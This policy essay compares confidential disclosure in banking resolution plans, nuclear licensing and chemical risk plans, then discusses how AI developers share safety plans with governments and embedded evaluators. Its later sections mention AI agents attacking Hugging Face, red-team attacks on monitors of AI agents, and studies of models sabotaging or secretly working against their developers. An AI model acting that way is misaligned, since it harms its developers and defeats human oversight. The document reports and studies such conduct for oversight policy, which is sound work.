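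They used this power in April 2016. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) announced that the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, had failed the test. The two agencies disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, each rejecting one plan that the other didn't. Neither agency rejected the plan of the eighth bank, Citigroup, but it still had shortcomings to fix. The Federal Reserve published its letters to all eight banks, so the public could read about the plans' flaws even though it couldn't read the full plans.

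Four of the five banks fixed their plans by the October deadline. Wells Fargo didn't, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up new foreign banks or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after the bank fixed its plan.

The agencies also published the framework they used to judge the plans. A day earlier, Congress's Government Accountability Office had warned that keeping it confidential could "undermine public and market confidence in resolution plans", according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*. A bank's rivals learn little from the framework, but outsiders need it to understand what a pass means.

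A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. In practice, the punishment may be lighter. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs banker who had recently left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York got confidential documents about a bank from a former colleague there. The documents came from the same kind of supervision as living wills, though they weren't living wills themselves. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's regulator and about $36 million to the Federal Reserve. AI evaluators and AI companies also hire from each other, so penalising the company that receives a leak might be as important as penalising the person responsible.

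### What the plans were worth in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in the spring of 2023. They were too small for section 165(d), which generally starts at $250 billion in assets, but came under a separate FDIC rule for insured banks with at least $50 billion. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, explains that section 165(d) plans deal with a whole banking group and the stability of the financial system, while the FDIC's rule concentrates on the practical work of taking over a bank.

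The plans helped very little. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) found that Signature hadn't filed one, because it failed in March 2023 and its first plan wasn't due until June. SVB had filed its first plan in December 2022, but the plan didn't list possible buyers or say how much cash the bank would need in a crisis. The FDIC usually took about four months to review a plan, so it hadn't given SVB any comments before the bank failed.

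The FDIC division that normally sells failed banks didn't help review SVB's plan, and its staff got access only on 9 March, the day before SVB failed. The plan's confidentiality doesn't explain why agency staff who would need it hadn't seen it. A developer that files a confidential safety plan with a government could have the same problem if the officials who receive it aren't the ones who would respond to an emergency.

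Some of the delay was deliberate. In November 2018 the FDIC suspended the filing requirement while it considered changing the rule, and it didn't restore the requirement for the largest banks until 2021. The FDIC Office of Inspector General estimated that SVB would otherwise have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021. The agency was also short of staff. In February 2023, 28 of the 97 positions in the branch that prepared for large failures were vacant.

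The FDIC had also expected more warning. Its model timeline allowed for months of heightened monitoring before a large regional bank failed, but it learned only one day before taking over SVB that the bank might fail. Staff had already drafted the legal documents for a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer, so they could set up two quickly.

A more detailed plan might not have helped much. Hill argues that bridge banks are usually costly because customers keep leaving, yet the FDIC's rule pushed banks to plan for one. He would rather sell a failed bank over a weekend. He also points out that a list of key employees in an old plan is less useful than being able to produce a current list when the bank fails.

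Credit Suisse, a much larger bank that had filed living wills with the American regulators, collapsed in the same month as SVB. Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it instead of forcing its bondholders to absorb the losses. Years of planning had not settled whether forcing losses on bondholders would hold up under American law. According to Hill, staff at the American securities regulator had noted that it would have faced legal challenges.

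### The rules for banks in 2026

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to drop the public section from the filings that insured banks make under its own rule, leaving only a confidential document. It would also stop judging whether the filings were credible and check only whether they met the requirements, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). The proposal would remove more than half of the required content, including the bank's own strategy for its failure. It would also raise the threshold to $100 billion in assets, exempting 16 of the 48 banks now covered, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026).

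The proposal could make the FDIC better prepared, because the agency would collect facts it needs on the day of a failure, such as a map of the bank's computer systems and the hour when the bank stops processing payments. A companion proposal would adjust the insurance fees of large banks that can quickly fill an online data room for potential buyers, which rewards banks for showing they can do this rather than for describing it well. But the public would lose its only direct view of these filings, and a bank with a hopeless strategy would no longer have to reveal it to anyone.

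The proposal doesn't change the section 165(d) living wills, and regulators still publish their letters about those. In September 2026 they released letters to 15 banking organisations (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). In May of that year, the letters to the eight most important American banks contained no new deficiencies or shortcomings. Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* calls this a marked departure, since in every earlier round at least some of the eight had received a shortcoming. Outsiders who see only the letters and the public sections of the plans would find it hard to tell whether the banks had improved or the regulators had become more lenient.

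### Whether to publish stress-test results

Regulators also run stress tests, which estimate how much money each bank would lose in a severe recession. Regulators can publish the results for each bank, whereas a living will is the bank's own account of what it would do. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra weighed the arguments for and against publication in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014).

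Publishing the results of bank stress tests helps investors avoid weak banks, which gives banks a reason to take fewer risks. Goldstein and Sapra also describe several costs. Banks lend to one another partly because nobody knows which of them will run short of money, and a published result can end that lending. A bank may choose investments that do well on the test rather than safe ones. Depositors may overreact to a poor result because they expect others to. Investors may also stop doing their own research, which leaves regulators with less to learn from market prices. Goldstein and Sapra still conclude that the benefits of publication outweigh the costs, because it makes the financial system more stable.

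In *Stress Tests and Disclosure* (2018), Goldstein and Yaron Leitner modelled how much a regulator should reveal. Suppose investors will fund a bank only if they think it is worth at least 100. Four banks are really worth 60, 90, 110 and 140 in a calm year, and 40, 80, 110 and 130 in a crisis. If investors know only a group's average, they value every bank in it at that average.

| What the regulator publishes | Banks funded in the calm year | Banks funded in the crisis |
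|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 (the average is 100) | 0 (the average is 90) |
| Only that the weakest bank failed | 3 (the others average 113) | 3 (the others average 107) |
| Every result | 2 | 2 |

If the regulator discloses nothing in the calm year, all four banks stay funded. In the crisis, disclosing nothing would ruin all four, and the regulator does best by naming the worst bank and saying nothing more about the rest.

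The banking argument for partial secrecy mostly doesn't apply to AI. Confidence makes a bank safer, because even a solvent bank can fail if people lose confidence in it, but it doesn't make an AI developer's model safer. If a regulator concealed which developers were weak, customers would trust a dangerous product. The risk of gaming does apply to AI, because a developer could train its model to pass a test it had seen in advance.

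A published result is also only as useful as the test behind it. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks, told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, and published the results, which helped to calm investors. European regulators passed Ireland's two largest banks in July 2010, but Ireland needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. European regulators also passed the Belgian-French bank Dexia in July 2011, and it needed a rescue that October.

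### Nuclear safety reports and security secrets

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report. The report describes the plant and shows how its safety systems would handle accidents such as a broken cooling pipe. NRC engineers question the company about the report, often for years, and then publish their own evaluation. Most of the company's report is also public, and the company has to keep it up to date. The NRC can refuse a licence or shut down a plant that it considers unsafe.

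The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mainly keeps secret information that could help someone sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. In 1980 Congress created a category called Safeguards Information, which includes detailed plans of a plant's alarms and guard posts. To see it, a person normally needs a work-related reason and a background check that includes fingerprinting. Someone who deliberately leaks it can go to prison for up to two years, and the NRC can also impose large fines. Congress told the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions necessary and to justify them in a quarterly report.

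The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps only part of its rule on attackers secret. It publishes the requirement that a plant be able to resist a violent assault by well-trained attackers who may have help from an employee, but not the number of attackers or their weapons. The NRC stages mock attacks at each plant at least every three years and gives Congress both a public and a secret summary. An AI developer that published its security level could likewise say how often outsiders test its defenses without describing those defenses.

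After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withheld much more information from the public. It took its whole website offline that October and restored it in stages, without many of the old documents. In October 2004 it closed its online library for another review, after reporters found sensitive material there.

In the same year, the NRC began withholding nearly all its documents about Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the Navy. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the plant. If enough of it had collected in one place, it could have started a nuclear chain reaction and killed a worker. The public didn't find out until the NRC mentioned the leak in a report to Congress more than a year later. The agency had also issued an order to the company in February 2007, which members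 of the public could have contested if they had known about it. After complaints from Congress, the NRC published the order and released many of the documents.

The policy was meant to keep information from terrorists, but it also hid a spill from the people who lived nearby. The spill could have been reported without describing guards or locks.

Some secrecy may protect the regulator as much as the plant. In 2012 Richard Perkins, an NRC engineer, complained to the inspector general that the agency had removed passages from his report on how a dam failure could flood nuclear plants. He believed the agency wanted to avoid embarrassment over how long it had known of the danger. The NRC said the passages could help someone attack a dam. A passage could be both embarrassing to the agency and useful to an attacker, so it helps to have someone other than the agency decide whether to withhold it.

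### How the public can contest a nuclear licence

Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a licence might affect can ask for a hearing. They usually have 60 days to show how the licence might affect them and to identify a specific error or omission, with evidence. A panel of NRC judges then decides whether to hear the case.

Someone who needs restricted documents to make that argument can apply to see them. The applicant has to explain why, pass any necessary background check and promise not to share the information. If the NRC's staff refuse, the applicant can appeal to a judge. A critic of the company can therefore read some of the restricted material. This is unusual, because access normally goes to officials and to people the company has chosen.

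The hearings can affect the outcome. In 2012 a panel refused to license a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, after campaign groups objected that a French company owned the applicant outright, which American law forbids. But challenges that involve secret information are hard to win. A group near the Diablo Canyon plant in California asked for a closed hearing on the effects of a terrorist attack on stored nuclear fuel. The NRC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

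These rights may also shrink. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings.

### Chemical plants and the reading rooms

Under the Clean Air Act, about 12,000 American sites that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan lists the site's accidents over the past five years, explains how the site prevents accidents, and describes the worst one that could happen.

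The EPA prescribes how to calculate the worst case. For a toxic gas, the company generally has to assume that its largest container empties in ten minutes, in weather that disperses the gas slowly. It then estimates how far the gas would travel and how many people live within that distance. Because companies use much the same assumptions, they can't easily choose a flattering scenario, and readers can compare plants.

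The EPA intended to put chemical plants' risk management plans online in 1999, but the FBI objected that an attacker could search the whole country for the plant where an attack would kill the most people. That August, Congress passed a law to keep the plans' worst-case scenarios off the internet. Since then, people have had to read them in federal reading rooms, where visitors must show identification and sign in. They may take notes but can't make copies.

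A visitor may see the scenarios for ten sites a month anywhere in the country, plus those that could affect the area where they live or work. Residents can therefore check their local plants in one visit, but one person trying to rank targets nationwide would need 100 years to read the scenarios for all 12,000 sites. A group of 100 people could still finish in a year.

Officials and approved researchers who leak the scenarios face fines of up to $1 million a year in total, but not prison. A company may share its own scenarios with anyone. The 1999 law also made most companies hold a public meeting to explain what their worst-case accident could do.

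Another solution is to remove the danger, so that a plant no longer needs to hide its worst-case scenario. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, the Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington, D.C., did this by replacing its railway tanks of chlorine with a much safer chemical.

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began a separate anti-terrorism programme for chemical sites. Companies reported which chemicals they held, and those with high-risk sites had to write security plans, which the department could reject. The plans were confidential, and officials needed training and a work-related reason to read them. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 sites. Congress let its legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, after one senator blocked an extension that the House had passed almost unanimously. The department could no longer require plans, inspect sites or check their workers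 against its list of suspected terrorists. Two years later Congress still hadn't revived the programme.

### The explosion at West, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertilizer company in the small town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, injured more than 260, and wrecked a nursing home, an apartment building and several schools.

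The company had filed a risk management plan, but only for its ammonia tanks, which survived. Ammonium nitrate wasn't on the EPA's list of chemicals, so the plan didn't have to mention it. The company should have reported the ammonium nitrate to the Department of Homeland Security under the anti-terrorism programme, but hadn't. It had declared 270 tons to the state of Texas under a law that gives communities a right to know about chemicals nearby.

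So a government office had the information. In its 2016 final report, the federal Chemical Safety Board found that the firefighters hadn't planned for a fire at the site and lacked training on how ammonium nitrate behaves. Residents didn't know they lived beside something that could explode, and the town had allowed building close to it for decades.

Secrecy played only a small part in the disaster in West, Texas, though people sometimes cite it as the cause. The EPA had asked the wrong question, the anti-terrorism programme had no way to detect companies that failed to report, and nobody had turned the chemical inventory form in the state's files into instructions for the fire department. Secrecy increased afterwards. In 2014 the Texas attorney general ruled that the state could withhold such inventories from the public because of terrorism, and suggested that people could drive around and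 ask companies what they stored.

The federal rules have changed with each administration since. The EPA tightened them in 2017, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024, when it required companies to answer questions from people living within six miles. In 2025 it said it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and it took down an online map of the sites. The EPA did not add ammonium nitrate to its list of regulated chemicals in any of these versions.

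### The three sectors compared

| | Banks (section 165(d)) | Nuclear plants | Chemical sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the document | The bank | The plant's owner | The site's owner |
| What the public sees | A summary, and the regulators' letters | Most of the safety report, and the NRC's evaluation | Most of the plan on request, and worst cases in reading rooms |
| What only approved people see | The detailed plan | Security details | Bulk data on worst cases |
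| Who decides what is secret | Regulators, under freedom of information law | The NRC, within limits set by Congress | Congress, in the 1999 law |
| Can a regulator reject it? | Yes, and restrict the bank | Yes, and refuse a licence | The EPA can demand changes, but doesn't approve plans in advance |
| Penalty for leaking | Up to a year in prison for officials | Up to two years in prison, and fines | Fines for officials and researchers |
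| What went wrong | Credit Suisse's regulators didn't use the planned method | Secrecy hid a uranium spill for a year | The plan at West left out the chemical that exploded |

### What AI regulators could copy

The legal duty to file is probably the most important feature, because filing was delayed or stopped whenever that duty was suspended or expired. SVB's plan was years late because the FDIC had suspended its rule, and the chemical anti-terrorism programme ended as soon as its law expired. A voluntary scheme for AI plans would be even easier to abandon.

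A standard template lets a regulator compare companies and see what each has left out. But it also focuses everyone on the dangers its designers thought of, as happened at West. An AI template should therefore include an open question about any serious danger the other questions miss, and the regulator should have to update the questions after an accident.

Regulators' power to reject living wills gave banks a reason to take them seriously. JPMorgan had to revise its plan in 2016 because regulators could restrict its business, as they later did with Wells Fargo. By comparison, California's SB 53 doesn't require any official to approve an AI developer's framework.

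The public part also has to include information that could embarrass the company. The banks' own summaries are weak in this respect, since a list of subsidiaries and officers is little help in judging whether a plan would work. The regulators' letters are much better because they include a verdict and reasons without reproducing the plan. If a government ever reviews AI safety plans in confidence, publishing its letters to the developers might be more useful than publishing the developers' own summaries.

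These rules work less well without people who understand the danger. Engineers can calculate how far chlorine will drift and check their calculations against past leaks. Nobody has a similar formula for how a superintelligent system might escape its developer's control, so a regulator couldn't prescribe a standard worst-case scenario. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, who can compare what the company wrote with what they see. Few people have equivalent training in AI, and many of them work for the developers.

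Large banks file their living wills every two or three years, and regulators may take a year to reply. AI developers release new models every few months, so a model might already be obsolete by the time a regulator rejected its plan. The regulator could instead review only the parts that change slowly, such as security and the conditions for stopping, and test the rest without notice.

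## Showing AI safety plans to governments and auditors in confidence

AI developers already show officials and auditors some documents that the public can't read. California and the European Union require some of this disclosure, and a few companies have let outsiders study their unredacted risk reports. None of these arrangements requires a company to hand over a complete safety plan, but they give some idea of how one could be shared and what would go wrong.

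### What the law lets companies keep from the public

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These grounds are broad, since "trade secrets" alone could cover most of the research in a safety plan. No official has to approve a redaction before publication.

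Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public doesn't receive these summaries, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. They cover a stage of development that outsiders rarely hear about, but an official can't check a developer's claim that a risk is low using only the developer's own summary. The office mostly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, so judging AI risk is new work for it.

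Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and a report on each of their riskiest models by the time the model goes on the European market. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. This is the closest any government has come to reading a safety plan in confidence, though a framework covers much less than a plan. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

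New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 let state officials request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The state then rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely, though developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. These could address a weakness in California's system, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to read what it redacted.

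### Federal bills and voluntary testing

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported on a Washington debate about whether Congress should override the states, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

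On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warned that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

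In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed principles for such a law. They include risk assessments, government testing and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could show key sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The government could block a model's release or even its training.

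An earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic was less favorable to regulators. Zvi thought it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that it would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Letting a regulator read a company's plan may do little good if the regulator can hardly ever act on it.

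Governments also test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company was among the first to sign agreements with both the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Testers can learn how a model behaves, but not how its developer would respond if a later model were more dangerous.

A company can also decline to take part. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic didn't submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. That raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. Ruberry also mentions growing concern that little was public about the Trump administration's own AI security framework. If a government keeps both its reviews and its rules secret,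 the public can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was easy.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) includes a form of confidential review. Whether a risk report needs outside review depends on the models' capabilities and on whether the published report is "significantly redacted" by Anthropic's definition. The reviewers get the full report, or one with minimal redactions, and publish their assessment.

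The rule gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, because heavy redaction can bring in a critic who has read the unredacted text. But Anthropic chooses the critic and makes the first judgement about whether its redactions are significant.

METR was already doing such reviews before the rule existed. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also interviewed key employees and got written answers to its questions. For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages left out of the public version and asked more than two dozen questions.

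METR also reviews the redactions. In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) considered how much material Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing it. METR tries to mark any conclusion that depends on evidence readers can't see. This helps readers because they can check the rest of its reasoning and know which parts they have to take on trust.

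The reviewer doesn't always agree with the company. According to Zvi's summary of METR's October review of a later risk report, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A reader of the redacted report could have made some of the same criticisms, but wouldn't have known whether the missing passages addressed them.

Reviewers who only read documents can also miss problems that testing would find. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and also found new ones. The developers presumably didn't know about these weaknesses, so even an unredacted safety plan wouldn't have mentioned them.

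### METR's report on four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review private evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. It divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity.

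METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could then decide which of their private evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over the report itself. This let four competitors take part in one assessment without seeing each other's confidential information.

It also made METR more careful about what it said. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities, though customers and legislators would probably most like to see those comparisons. According to one reader, METR admitted in a footnote that companies could leave the process without anyone finding out, and that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. The reader concluded that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR stood by its conclusions and called the exercise an excellent step forward,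 but wanted clearer standards next time for what the assessor and the public should see.

### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei said that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. A few weeks later Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what the evaluators could publish, and that as late as 5 October they wanted strict editorial control.

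The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. One source said the companies were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second restriction could do a lot of damage, because a team that has worked inside several companies is much more likely to notice when one of them is unusually careless.

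Both companies disputed at least part of the account. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

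These replies don't resolve the hardest disagreement. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk can be what a lab considers crucial intellectual property. If a model behaves well only because of a secret training method that sometimes fails, the company could reasonably call the method a trade secret, and the evaluator could reasonably say that nobody can understand the risk without knowing about it.

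Evaluators had already published their own terms. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than 100 signatories asked for full editorial control and for several evaluation organisations at each company. They also said evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings. By the time of the Reuters report, more than 200 researchers had signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

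Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, doesn't fit these conditions well. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is paying for its work. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Faculty may still do a good job, but Accenture could lose a valuable partnership if Faculty's report is critical.

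The Hugging Face investigation shows how redaction works with evaluators who have no such partnership. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but needed six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two groups also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from the redactions.

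The evaluators told readers that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their drafting, editing and redaction. So an evaluator with full legal control over its text may still soften it in order to be invited back. A legal duty to admit evaluators would reduce this pressure more than a better contract would.

### How the talks ended

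Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of its safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. It reached an agreement with METR first.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

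Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Under one of them, Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge.

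| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve the report |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | The evaluator, apart from redactions, which it can challenge publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see | Much the same as the second tier |
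| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Apollo, apart from redactions and what it learns only from staff |

Under OpenAI's agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning in a meeting, and nobody wrote it down, OpenAI can keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is then allowed to say that OpenAI declined, so readers can learn that something is missing, but not what it is.

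Critics thought OpenAI had broken Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before taking the conversation further. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

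Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. They had worked closely on the METR investigation, and they thought the new structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. Zvi notes that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were fair, they could make the researchers' former colleagues nervous about talking to an assessor.

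Zvi was glad the programme existed and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners. But he noticed that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is the most serious gap for an outsider who wants to know about a confidential safety plan. Apollo Research itself had warned six weeks earlier, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions.

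### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face report at METR, doesn't think a trusted auditor's verdict is enough, however good the auditor's access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that people have moved too quickly to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on tests of its behaviour only because its training taught it to do well on those tests. Developers' claims are also too vague to prove or disprove.

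An accountant can audit a company because there are rules about what counts as revenue. AI safety has no such rules yet, so Cotra wants investigators to behave more like scientists, who suggest what might be going wrong, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

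She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence, the most surprising being that competitors can learn from each other. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who study rivals' reports to learn how they train and monitor their models, but find too little detail to copy. Competitors could share the evidence privately instead, but she says people have tried this and found it very hard for legal and social reasons.

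Her second reason is that scientists outside the companies could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would profit much less than the companies from going faster, so they would probably accept more delay for more safety. If evaluators have to show their evidence, other scientists can also tell which evaluators are competent, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator and present a favourable verdict as proof.

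Cotra accepts some limits on disclosure. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but didn't publish its prompts or code, and companies will always want some redactions. She thinks a careful reader of that report can still interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

Her first reason is the hardest for companies to accept, because the benefit she describes, that competitors would learn from the evidence, is what companies want to avoid. As with other safety research, how much a company would lose depends on whether the evidence would also help rivals improve their products. A detailed account of how a company catches misbehaving AI agents probably wouldn't, so there is a strong case for publishing it.

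### Leaks, trade secrets and weak regulators

Every additional reader could leak a confidential plan, but a few extra readers may not matter much. Suppose each person who reads it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If ten executives have read it, the chance of a leak is

1 − 0.999^10 = 1.0%.

Suppose each person who reads a confidential document has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it. If ten employees have read it, the chance of a leak is 1.0%, and adding six evaluators raises this to 1.6%. If 500 employees have read it, the chance is 39.4%, and the same six evaluators raise it only to 39.7%. A company that shares a document with its whole research staff therefore can't say that showing it to six more people would be reckless. A company has a better argument for withholding a document that only a handful of people have seen.

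The calculation leaves out hacking. A regulator or evaluator that stores plans from several developers is an attractive target, and one break-in could expose them all. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it can't match the security budget of a large AI company. A developer can avoid making another copy of its most sensitive documents by letting evaluators read them only on its own machines, as METR's staff can with their Anthropic hardware.

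Trade secrets are harder to protect because an evaluator who moves to a rival lab will remember which experiments failed. A waiting period before joining a competitor would reduce this risk. Unlike a ban on working at two labs, it would still allow METR to examine several companies.

Governments may also read safety plans poorly, but because they are short of staff, as the FDIC was when Silicon Valley Bank failed. They have to compete for recruits with some of the best-paying companies in the world. They are also still learning how embedded evaluation should work. The EU's AI Office, for instance, asked outside experts for advice on the subject in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

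A regulator can also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Hot Air, in a very hostile opinion piece, claims that Amodei's proposals would give power over the whole industry to a network of people with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It treats the network as proof of a scheme, which is a big leap, since some ties are hard to avoid in a field as small as AI safety. But the worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, and confidentiality makes them harder to notice. Publishing the evidence would help, because a biased evaluator has trouble hiding a bad argument from readers who can see the evidence for themselves.

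A confidential reader also needs to be able to act on what it reads. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. If an evaluator discovers in January that a safeguard doesn't work, it should be able to tell the board at once, and the government if the board does nothing, rather than wait for a March report that the company may redact. In their open letter, evaluators also ask for protection from retaliation, which matters most in a case like this.

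### Sorting an imagined plan

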